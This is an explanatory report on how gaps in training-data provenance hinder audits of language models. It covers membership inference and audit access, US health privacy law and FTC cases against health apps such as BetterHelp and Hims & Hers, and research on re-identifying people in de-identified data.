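# Training data provenance gaps and their consequences for auditing model behavior

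## What data provenance is and what an audit needs from it

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, on what terms someone obtained it, and what anyone has done to it since. This record is often incomplete for AI training data, so auditors have to work without the missing parts. For example, a regulator may ask an auditor whether a company trained a language model on messages that clients typed to their therapists in a counselling app, and the auditor may have to investigate without a full record of the training data.

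Talkspace, an American company whose clients exchange messages with therapists, has collected about 140 million of those messages and has used its data to train a chatbot, according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. The company has more or less disclosed where the chatbot's training data came from, but the details are unclear. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, lists diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes among the roughly 450 million pieces of data behind the chatbot, which leaves open whether the clients' own words are included. The company's chief executive, Jon Cohen, also told TD Securities, an investment bank, that the model is "a mental health LLM on top of other LLMs" (large language models), so it also relies on training data that some other developer chose.

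To answer the question properly, the auditor has to know which version of which model it concerns and every dataset that went into that version. They need the messages, or a good sample, in the form the developer would have used, since software may have removed names or split up long conversations. They need dates, because a message that a client wrote after training ended cannot have been in the data. They also need the terms, because a client may have agreed to one use and not to another. Finally, they have to know where else the same words exist. Proof News describes a case in which lawyers for a nurse practitioner's former employer obtained a court order for her Talkspace messages and produced the transcript in her discrimination suit. A developer could in principle get the words from a copy like that one rather than from the app.

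### The record and the training corpus

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of 95 publications, uses "provenance" narrowly to mean a data source's origin and creation, and calls the history of its later changes "lineage". An auditor needs both, as well as the terms of use, so the wider sense of provenance covers all three. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a full record for each part of a model's data. It would include the source, the collection method, the license and any restrictions, the filtering and deduplication, the exact dataset version used in training, and the names of the people who approved each step.

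The training corpus is all the data that a developer trains a model on, usually in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as therapy notes, to fit the model to a task or style. Different developers can use the same dataset for different stages. Text that a user types into a finished chatbot is not part of the corpus and does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can become part of a later corpus if the company saves the conversation and trains on it.

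A denial about one training stage therefore doesn't establish anything about the other. Talkspace can vouch for its own fine-tuning data, but only the developer of the underlying model could check whether the pre-training corpus contains stray copies of counselling messages, and even the developer may not be able to.

### Missing, undisclosed and wrong records

A provenance gap is a point where the record fails, sometimes because the developer never knew the data's origin. Much of the public training data for language models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Common Crawl does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality. If someone posted a client's message online, a developer who downloads the archive receives it as one more web page. Image collections have the same problem. *How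 Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), an audit of the web-scraped dataset CommonPool, recommends that future releases include the web page from which each sample came. The audit also checked metadata, copyright notices and watermarks for signs that owners had restricted the use of their images, and each method found a mostly different set of samples.

In other cases the developer knows where the data came from but does not disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its indicators and added companies between the two years, so the drop is not a clean measure of growing secrecy. But most of the companies scored in both years did worse, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

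Outsiders can't always tell whether a provenance record is missing or just undisclosed. The table of music-generating systems in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) uses a single code for data that is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web, and 43 of its 105 rows have only that code.

A record can also be wrong, either from the start or because the facts have since changed. Web pages and datasets change, and Hohensinner and colleagues note that earlier versions may become inaccessible. Ojewale and colleagues similarly complain that the standard documents for datasets and models describe them only at a single moment. Talkspace may be an example of an outdated record. In 2022 its chief legal officer wrote to three US senators that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes". The chatbot came later, and one can argue that a mental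 health chatbot is a therapeutic purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also reports that users had consented to share the data that went into it. Still, an auditor who relied on the 2022 letter to trace the messages would probably have missed the chatbot.

Disclosure closes a provenance gap only when the developer has an accurate record that it hasn't published. If the developer doesn't know where the data came from, an auditor won't learn it from an honest entry such as "web crawl". Publishing a wrong record spreads the error, though it also gives outsiders a chance to notice it. Correcting the error requires another source of the facts, such as the app's own logs of who received its data.

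### How a model scores text

When the provenance record is inadequate, the auditor has only the model to examine. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To score an existing text, the auditor looks up the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, often divided by the number of tokens to give an average. It is zero if the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes harder to predict. Perplexity puts the average loss on a more intuitive scale. With base-2 logarithms, it is 2 raised to the power of the average loss. For example, if the four tokens of a message have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the negative logarithms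 are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The average loss is 2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the corpus, so text from the corpus tends to have a lower loss than similar text from outside it. But a stock phrase like "how have you been sleeping?" will have a low loss in any competent model, even if this app's messages weren't in its corpus. An auditor who finds a low loss has to work out whether it comes from training on the text or from the text being easy to predict.

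### What an audit may be looking for

"Was it trained on our messages?" is a question about membership, meaning whether the messages were in the training corpus. It is easy to confuse with related questions, such as whether the model memorized them. A model has memorized a message if it can reproduce it exactly or nearly so, for example by completing the second half word for word when given the first. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, define the membership test formally. If D is the collection that a developer trained a model on and C is a set of candidate texts, the test tries to find C ∩ D, the candidates that are also in D. They note that research on memorization usually concerns only the members that a model can reproduce closely. A message can be a member without being memorized, so an auditor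 who fails to extract it has not shown that it was absent from the corpus.

Leakage is the disclosure of information about people in the training data through a model's outputs or scores. Memorization does not always cause leakage, since a model that recites a famous poem discloses nothing about anyone. A membership test can leak information even if the model never repeats a word of its training data. For example, if a test establishes that a named person's messages were in a counselling corpus, it also reveals that the person sought counselling. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which lets data owners check for unauthorized training, may also expose private information.

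Bias concerns how a model treats groups of people, for example whether it urges men to see a doctor and women to rest when both describe the same symptoms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a simple measure called the fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. An auditor can estimate this gap without seeing the training corpus, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether the training data caused it.

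### How much the auditor can see

At the lowest level of access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. It lets the auditor try to extract memorized text, compare answers across groups, and run some membership tests. For example, Hallinan and colleagues have a model continue the opening of a text many times and measure how much the results overlap with the real ending. Access to token probabilities, one form of what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, lets the auditor calculate loss and perplexity directly. White-box access includes the weights, which are the model's parameters, so the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it.

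None of these levels includes the training corpus. Casper and colleagues put it under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's internal evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also says that white-box access typically excludes the training data, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the data as part of it. An auditor offered "white-box access" should therefore find out whether it includes the data. Most auditors will not be offered white-box access at all. *AI Forensics* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to training data as highly limited.

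More access to a model does not always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small classifiers and found that access to a model's internals barely improved estimates of the fairness gap, and that the number of queries mattered more. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, while audits that used only outputs did no better than guessing. The simulations did not vary access to training data, the kind of access that matters most for the counselling app.

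An auditor who has the corpus can largely determine whether it contains a message by searching for it, although an exact search may miss altered or shortened messages. Even when the search finds a message, its origin may still be unknown. If the auditor finds a client's sentence in a batch of web pages, they know the developer had it, but not whether it originally leaked from the app, came through a data broker, or was posted by the client.

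### Measuring a test's mistakes

An auditor without the training corpus has to infer whether a text was in it, and some of the inferences will be wrong. Suppose they try a test on 10,000 messages (an invented figure) whose membership in the corpus they already know.

| | Test flags as member | Test does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
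| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members that the test flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags, 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are members, 800 out of 1,250, or 64%.

Precision depends on how common members are. If only 100 of the 10,000 messages were members and the test had the same error rates, it would flag 80 members and 495 non-members, and precision would fall to about 14%. To estimate precision, the auditor needs to know roughly how many of the candidate messages went into the corpus, which a provenance record would have shown.

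All these figures also depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for flagging a message. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, a test with a respectable AUC can still identify few members when the auditor allows very few false accusations.

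*Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) is an early study of whether users could find out, from a model's ranking of possible next words, if a developer had trained it on their messages. On small models of an older design, the test reached an AUC of 1 when the corpus held a few hundred people's text. With 4,000 people, the AUC was around 0.9 and precision was below 0.8, and results worsened further at 10,000. The precision figures come from trials with equal numbers of people whose text was and wasn't in the training data, a much more favorable mix than an auditor is likely to face with one app's messages and a corpus drawn from the web.

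## How health data falls outside privacy law, and what the FTC's cases found

An auditor who can't search a training corpus can instead ask the company behind an app who received the app's data. The auditor could then trace the data to a model's developer if every later holder also had to record where it got the data and where it sent it, but American law rarely requires this. The country's best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies only to certain kinds of organization, and health data often leaves those organizations or never passes through them.

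### Who HIPAA covers

HIPAA applies to "covered entities" and their "business associates". Covered entities are health plans (including insurers), clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. Business associates are contractors that handle patient data for covered entities. Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote, these organizations need a patient's authorization to disclose identifiable health information, except for purposes it lists, such as treatment and payment.

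Suppose a clinic diagnoses a woman with depression. HIPAA restricts what the clinic can do with the diagnosis. If she types it into a mood-tracking app she found in an app store, HIPAA doesn't restrict what the app's developer does with it, because the developer is neither a covered entity nor working for one. If the clinic had hired the developer to monitor its patients, HIPAA would protect the same entry in the same app. An auditor who finds the diagnosis in a corpus can't tell from the text whether HIPAA protected it.

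Many people wrongly assume that HIPAA applies to anyone who has their health information, according to *Ring the Alarm* (Tatum, 2025), a law review note on health apps. Some companies have encouraged this mistake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, warns in its guidance for businesses that claims of HIPAA compliance may deceive consumers. Its examples include GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and BetterHelp, an online counselling service.

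HIPAA can cover data from some pages of a hospital's website but not others. In 2022 HHS told hospitals that HIPAA could apply to tracking data from their public pages, for example when a tracker linked a visitor's IP address to a page about a particular disease. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down that part of the guidance.

Even where HIPAA applies, patients can trace only some disclosures of their health data. They can ask a covered entity for a list of its disclosures over the past six years, but the list leaves out those made for treatment, payment and the organization's own operations, and those the patient authorized.

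### De-identified data

A covered entity can take data outside HIPAA by de-identifying it, and the Privacy Rule offers two ways to do this. Under the Safe Harbor method, the organization removes 18 kinds of identifiers relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet (IP) addresses
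- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- identifiers for vehicles and for devices
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- places smaller than a state, except that the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates directly related to the patient, except the year, with all ages over 89 grouped as "90 or older"
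- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The organization must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient. A hypothetical note about a named 34-year-old from ZIP code 02139, admitted on March 3, 2024 with postpartum psychosis, would keep only the age, the diagnosis, the year of admission, and the first three digits of the ZIP code.

The other method, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information the recipient could reasonably get. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS has not set a number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree. Because this method has no fixed list of identifiers to remove, an organization can keep exact dates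 or smaller areas if the expert finds that other changes to the data reduce the risk enough.

Once the data meets either standard, the Privacy Rule stops applying to it. A hospital can sell the records, publish them or give them to an AI developer without asking its patients, and it doesn't have to include the transfer in the list of disclosures that patients can request. A contractor can do the same if its contract with the hospital lets it de-identify the data.

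De-identification gives patients some protection, though researchers have linked some nameless records back to people. It also makes provenance harder to establish, because it removes medical record numbers, admission dates and web addresses, which an auditor would use to match a record in a corpus to its source. The hospital can attach a code that lets it find the original patient, but it can't tell recipients how to decode it. A developer may therefore know that it trained on "de-identified clinical notes" from a particular vendor and still be unable to tell a patient whether her note was among them.

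### Data that patients move to an app

HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their own records, which they can have sent to an app. If HIPAA doesn't cover the app's developer, it stops protecting the copy once the app receives it, though the hospital must still protect the original.

HHS has recently made it easier to move medical records to personal health apps. A rule issued in November 2026 requires these transfers to be free, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The rule also cuts the time an organization has to answer a patient's request from 30 days to 15, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. It takes effect on January 19, 2027, and organizations have to comply by July 19. Patients who want to change doctors or check their own test results will benefit, but more complete medical records will probably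 end up with companies that HIPAA doesn't bind.

Some of those companies develop AI. Experts see a similar gap in the law for AI companies whose health models examine patients' records (Johnson, 2026, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*). If a patient uploads her records to such a model, the company's own terms largely determine whether it trains on them. The hospital's files might show that it sent a copy to an app at the patient's request, but HIPAA doesn't require the app to record what happens to the copy after that.

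### Data that is already public

About twenty states have privacy laws that apply across sectors, so they cover many apps that HIPAA doesn't, but they usually exempt "publicly available" information. The California Consumer Privacy Act's exemption covers information lawfully available from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public. It also covers information made available by someone the consumer gave it to, unless the consumer had restricted it to a specific audience. Oregon's law similarly excludes data from government records and widely distributed media, and data that a company reasonably understood the consumer to have lawfully made public.

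Suppose someone describes their bipolar disorder on an open web forum, and a company's crawler copies the page. The company can argue that the post is not personal data under either law. If that argument holds, the writer can't use those laws to find out whether the company has the post or to have it deleted. Similarly, if a transcript like the one from the nurse practitioner's discrimination suit became part of a public court file, a developer could argue that it came from a government record, even though its author wrote it for her therapist.

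The exemptions don't cover a stolen therapy transcript that a hacker posts online, because posting it doesn't make it "lawfully" available. But a crawler collects that transcript in the same way as a forum post that its author chose to make public. To apply the exemptions correctly, the developer would need to know how each page became public, and web crawls usually lack that provenance information.

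The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exemption. A company that collects someone's personal data from a public web page still needs a legal basis for using it. Health data gets extra protection. The GDPR relaxes this protection when the person has "manifestly" made the data public, but the company must still meet the regulation's other requirements. It generally has to tell people where it got their data and whether the source was public, unless contacting them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Developers that crawl billions of pages are likely to rely on that exception. People can also ask a company for any information it has about the source of their data, but this doesn't help much if the company kept no record of the source.

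### Other sector laws and state health laws

Privacy laws for education and finance have the same kind of boundary. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act protects student records at schools that receive federal education funding, but generally not what a student types into a study app at home. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers banks and other financial institutions, and mostly lets them share customer data with outside companies if they notify customers and let them opt out. It probably doesn't cover what a person tells a general-purpose chatbot about their debts.

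Some states have passed laws specifically for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires companies to get consent before they collect or share consumer health data beyond what a requested service needs, and a signed authorization before they sell it. People can demand a list of all third parties that received their data, and they can sue over violations. Nevada passed a similar law that doesn't allow private suits. Oregon's general privacy law also lets people ask for a list of specific third parties, but the company may list everyone it gives any personal data to instead of only those that received the requester's data.

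Such a list could help an auditor trace counselling messages by showing where to look next. The auditor would then have to repeat the request with each recipient, and not all of them would have the same duty to answer. Washington's law also excludes de-identified and publicly available data, so those two gaps remain.

### The FTC's two tools

Much of what the public knows about where health apps send data comes from the FTC, which has used two legal tools against these apps. The first is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company can violate it by misleading consumers about something important to them, including by leaving out a material fact. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

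Section 5 applies to companies in almost every sector, including most of those that HIPAA covers. It works best when a company has broken a promise, but the FTC also uses it against companies that share sensitive health data without clear consent. In a case against Vitagene, a DNA testing company, the FTC treated a privacy policy change as unfair because it allowed broader sharing of data the company had already collected from customers, even though the company had not yet acted on the change. The same reasoning could apply to a counselling app that rewrote its policy to allow AI training on old messages, though the Vitagene case was about data sharing, not training.

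The other tool is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to notify affected people, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach. Congress ordered the rule in 2009 with electronic health records in mind, and the FTC didn't enforce it for more than a decade. The FTC announced a broad reading of the rule in its *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021). Under that reading, the rule covered an app if it could draw data from more than one source, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker. Disclosing health data without the user's authorization counted as a breach, even if no one had hacked the app.

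The FTC wrote this reading into the rule in 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in its summary, *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability to Unauthorized App Disclosures*, that the amended rule covers most health and wellness apps, including those that track sleep, fertility, diet or mental health. The firm thinks the FTC has in effect turned a breach notification rule into a privacy rule. The amendment also requires companies to state in the notice who acquired users' data, by name or at least by description.

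This notice would be a small provenance record that users receive without asking. However, it covers only disclosures that the user didn't authorize, so a company that believes it had consent won't send one. The company also doesn't have to find out what the recipients did with the data.

The FTC can seek civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, for violations of the notification rule, but generally not for a first violation of Section 5 alone. In those Section 5 cases, it can still negotiate a payment to fund customer refunds.

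### How the data left the apps

In the FTC's cases, the apps sent data to advertising and analytics companies mainly through tracking pixels, software development kits (SDKs), and uploaded customer lists. A tracking pixel is code on a web page that makes the visitor's browser report an action, such as submitting a form, to another company. An SDK is ready-made code that developers build into a phone app, and it can send similar reports, usually called events. When a company uploads a customer list, an advertising platform matches the email addresses to its own users, so the company can show those people ads or find others who resemble them.

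An event name like "purchase" may not disclose much about a person's health, but developers can create events with more descriptive names. Flo, a period and ovulation tracker, had one called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". The analytics company received the event with an identifier for the user's device, so it could work out that the owner of a particular phone was pregnant.

A platform can match a customer list to its own users even when the email addresses on the list are hashed. A hash function turns each address into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse, but the platform can hash its users' addresses in the same way and look for identical strings. According to the FTC, BetterHelp hashed the addresses it uploaded, and between 2017 and 2018 Facebook still matched more than 4 million of the over 7 million addresses to its users.

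An outsider can sometimes detect pixels and SDKs by watching what a browser or phone transmits. A list sent directly between companies' servers doesn't pass through the user's device, so an auditor would need records from the sender or the recipient.

### Flo, GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom

The table shows what the FTC alleged about four companies and what each paid to settle. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations.

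| Company | Recipients | Technical means | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo (2021) | Facebook, Google, AppsFlyer, Flurry | SDKs | None |
| GoodRx (2023) | Facebook, Google, Criteo, Branch, Twilio | Pixels, SDKs, customer lists | $1.5 million civil penalty |
| BetterHelp (2023) | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo, Pinterest | Pixels, customer lists | $7.8 million for refunds |
| Premom (2023) | Google, AppsFlyer, Umeng, Jiguang | SDKs | $100,000 civil penalty, plus $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC |

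Flo had promised to keep its users' health data private, but the FTC alleged that from 2016 to 2019 Flo told outside companies about users' periods and pregnancies, and that it stopped only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the practice. The settlement required Flo to notify the affected users, tell the recipients to destroy the data, get consent before sharing health data again and have an outside expert review its privacy practices. The FTC used only Section 5, though two of its commissioners argued at the time that it should have used the notification rule as well.

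GoodRx was the first company the FTC accused of breaking that rule. Tatum recounts that GoodRx told users it would "never" share their personal information with advertisers, then allegedly shared it for years. In one instance, according to the FTC, GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them health-related ads.

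In its intake questionnaire, BetterHelp asked people about topics like depression and suicidal thoughts, and assured them that their answers would stay between them and their counselor. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp shared some of the answers with Facebook, including whether a person had been in therapy before. The lists of email addresses were sensitive even without any answers because, as the FTC points out, the fact that someone uses a mental health or fertility app can itself be health information.

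Premom, a fertility app, had promised not to share health data without users' consent. The FTC alleged that the app sent fertility data to Google and the marketing company AppsFlyer, and device identifiers and precise locations to two Chinese analytics companies, Umeng and Jiguang. The FTC invoked the notification rule against both Premom and GoodRx, which is why both companies paid civil penalties. BetterHelp's much larger payment went to its customers as partial refunds.

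The settlements with GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom also ban the companies from sharing health data for advertising. All four companies had to tell recipients to delete the data they had received. Deletion depends on the recipients' cooperation and may not cover copies they have already passed on or combined with other data.

Tatum argues that GoodRx's users could not have sued the company themselves, because federal courts require some harm beyond a broken privacy promise. Flo's users were able to sue under a California wiretapping law, and in August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had violated that law by collecting their data through the app.

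### Hims & Hers

The FTC's latest major case of this kind is still in court. On July 29, 2026, the FTC, Utah and Los Angeles County's lawyers acting for California sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells treatments for conditions such as erectile dysfunction, hair loss and depression. Customers answer 25 to 50 questions about their medical history. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), Hims is an intermediary that passes customers' information to medical providers and pharmacies but is neither itself.

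The complaint quotes a promise on the Hims website that sensitive information was "only accessed by the medical providers managing your care". Hims also advertised the service as "private, and secure", and some of the influencers it paid to promote the service called it "discreet".

An unredacted version of the complaint, which the FTC (2026) filed in August, alleges that Hims uploaded about 14 million customer email addresses to Meta between September 2020 and June 2023, and that Meta matched about 10 million of them to its users. Some addresses may have been on several lists, so the number of people could be smaller. The resulting advertising audiences had names that indicated what the people in them wanted treated, such as "All Time Hims ED Purchasers" ("ED" stands for erectile dysfunction).

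Other names used code words, such as "Apollo" for mental health and "Zeus" for erectile dysfunction. The FTC alleges that Hims told Meta what the words meant, and that Meta's internal messages included abbreviations for the conditions in parentheses next to them. Hims also used Meta's pixel and a tool that connects a company's servers directly to Meta's. Through these, Hims reported about 8 million registrations and attempted treatment purchases, along with details such as people's email addresses and the type of treatment.

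Besides sharing data with Meta, Hims allegedly gave Snap, the company behind Snapchat, five lists with more than a million email addresses, and it placed pixels from at least 13 other companies on its site, including Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Reddit. The FTC says the sharing with advertising platforms continued until at least May 2024.

Hims calls the allegations "baseless", according to Cunningham's *FTC sues Hims & Hers, alleging it shared people's health data with Meta and Snap* (2026). In October the company asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main argument on privacy is that its privacy policy said it might share client information with advertisers, according to Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026). The FTC's case relies on the impression that the company's website, advertisements and influencers gave. The judge will have to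 consider whether a disclosure in a privacy policy can make up for assurances that customers were much more likely to see. He has scheduled a hearing for January 7, 2027.

Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the case in November, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Kaul joins lawsuit against Hims & Hers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Hims & Hers faces seven states as five join FTC privacy and billing suit*, counts 16 claims in the amended complaint, up from nine. Many of them concern how Hims billed its customers, the other main subject of the suit.

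The privacy claims rely on fairly old laws. Venable's *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the original complaint, points out that California and Utah used their general consumer protection laws even though both have modern privacy laws with special protections for sensitive data. California also invoked the right to privacy in its state constitution. The FTC didn't use the Health Breach Notification Rule, although it had applied that rule to similar practices at GoodRx and Premom.

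### The rule after the 2026 rescission

On September 9, 2026 the FTC withdrew its 2021 policy statement on health apps. The breach notification rule, as amended in 2024, is still in force and contains the main parts of the broad reading that the statement had announced. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* cites the 2024 amendment and gives as one of its reasons that rulemaking has "superseded" the statement. Some headlines gave the impression that apps no longer had to report breaches, and Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* called the withdrawn statement a "rule".

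The withdrawal may still matter for older conduct. The amendment took effect in July 2024, and the FTC alleges that Hims shared data until at least May of that year. To apply the notification rule to that period, the agency would have had to rely on the earlier wording, as it did against GoodRx and Premom with the support of the 2021 statement. This may be one reason the rule is absent from the Hims complaint, but the FTC has not explained its absence.

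It is also unclear how keen the present commissioners are to enforce the amended rule. Johnson reports that the vote to withdraw the statement was unanimous, but that President Trump had already fired the commission's Democratic members. Andrew Ferguson, now the chair, voted against the 2024 amendment when he was in the minority. Companies might also challenge the amendment in court. Tatum believes the FTC acted within its authority, but acknowledges that the agency's inconsistent enforcement and later changes have exposed the rule to closer scrutiny. If the FTC doesn't enforce the rule, companies have less reason to tell users which advertisers or AI developers received their data.

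### From advertising to training data

All five cases are about advertising, and none traces anyone's data into a training corpus. An auditor could not cite the Hims complaint as evidence that a language model was trained on Hims customers' answers. Much of what the apps sent was short event reports and lists of addresses, which look very different from the messages a chatbot developer would want. In a separate case, the dating site OkCupid did give users' photos to an AI company, Clarifai.

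The BetterHelp case is the most relevant to model training. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp put no limits on how Facebook and other recipients could use the data, which left them free to use it for their own research and product development. That could include training a model. Users had no way to rule out that Facebook had trained a model on their data, though the allegation doesn't show that it did.

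A recipient instructed to delete a dataset could still keep a model it had already trained on the data. The settlements with Flo, GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom did not require companies to delete models or algorithms, though the FTC has required this in other cases, including one over children's voice recordings from Amazon's Alexa.

If the FTC's allegations are right, millions of people gave health information to a service and could not trace where it went. Flo's users needed a newspaper investigation to find out. The companies, however, often had quite good records. One of the lists Hims uploaded to Snap was named "AllTime_Hers_MH_SignUps_06092022", which includes the brand, the type of treatment and what appears to be the date. The customers on the list would not have known it existed, but an investigator with the power to demand documents could use such a file name to trace the data at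 least as far as the first recipient.

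## How far removing names protects people in a dataset

After a hospital sells de-identified records to an AI developer, its patients' privacy depends largely on how hard it is to re-identify them, that is, to link a record back to a particular person. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how often re-identification would succeed in practice.

### Linking records without names

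The basic method for identifying people in nameless records is to compare the records with a list that includes names and look for details that appear in both. Details useful for this, such as a birth date or a ZIP code, are called quasi-identifiers. They narrow down who a record is about without naming anyone.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, paid $20 for the list of 54,805 registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Most states then collected data on hospital stays, and many shared or sold it. The data often included patients' ZIP codes, birth dates and sex but not their names, so anyone with both datasets could try to match them. In 1997 Sweeney had used these three details to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, according to the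 Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*. She estimated from 1990 census figures that the combination was probably unique for 87% of Americans.

### How many people share the same details

A simple calculation shows why a ZIP code, birth date and sex are usually enough to single someone out. Suppose a ZIP code has 10,000 residents whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years. With 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two sexes, there are 58,400 possible combinations. Each of the other 9,999 residents has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a particular woman's birth date and sex, so the probability that she is unique is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%.

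The figure falls as the number of residents rises, and the same calculation gives about 60% for a place with 30,000 residents. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) used the 2000 census's actual counts of people by age and sex in every ZIP code and found that 63% of Americans were unique. For 1990, Golle's figure was 61%, well below Sweeney's 87%. Golle couldn't explain the difference without knowing more about how Sweeney had collected and analyzed the data.

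HIPAA's Safe Harbor method usually cuts the birth date to a year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, while leaving sex unchanged. There are 160 combinations of birth year and sex, so in a three-digit area with 350,000 residents, an average of about 2,190 people share each one. Golle found that even with the full ZIP code, birth year and sex singled out only 0.2% of Americans.

But medical records also contain diagnoses. If one person in 10,000 has a certain disease, we would expect only about 0.2 people with it among those 2,190. A patient with the disease then has roughly an 80% chance of being the only person of her age and sex in the area who has it.

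To use this, someone would need to know from another source, such as a news report, that she has the disease. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State, which included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no patient names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, the researchers matched 35 of them to a single record each.

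### Film ratings, phone locations and activity trackers

Birth dates and ZIP codes are obvious quasi-identifiers, so a data holder can remove them or make them vaguer. This is harder when almost any detail could help to identify someone. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could probably find the rest, even if the rating dates were up to two weeks off and some of the information was wrong.

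Their method scores every record by how well it fits what the searcher knows, and accepts the best one only if it fits well enough. It works because most people have rated only a tiny fraction of all films, including some that few others have seen. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset was similar. The researchers compared the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and found records that appeared to belong to known users and to reveal their political preferences.

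Phone locations are similarly distinctive. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of data that recorded the locations of 1.5 million people by the hour and by the nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone* reports a lower share, nearly 75%, for people in Shenzhen, China, who made frequent calls.

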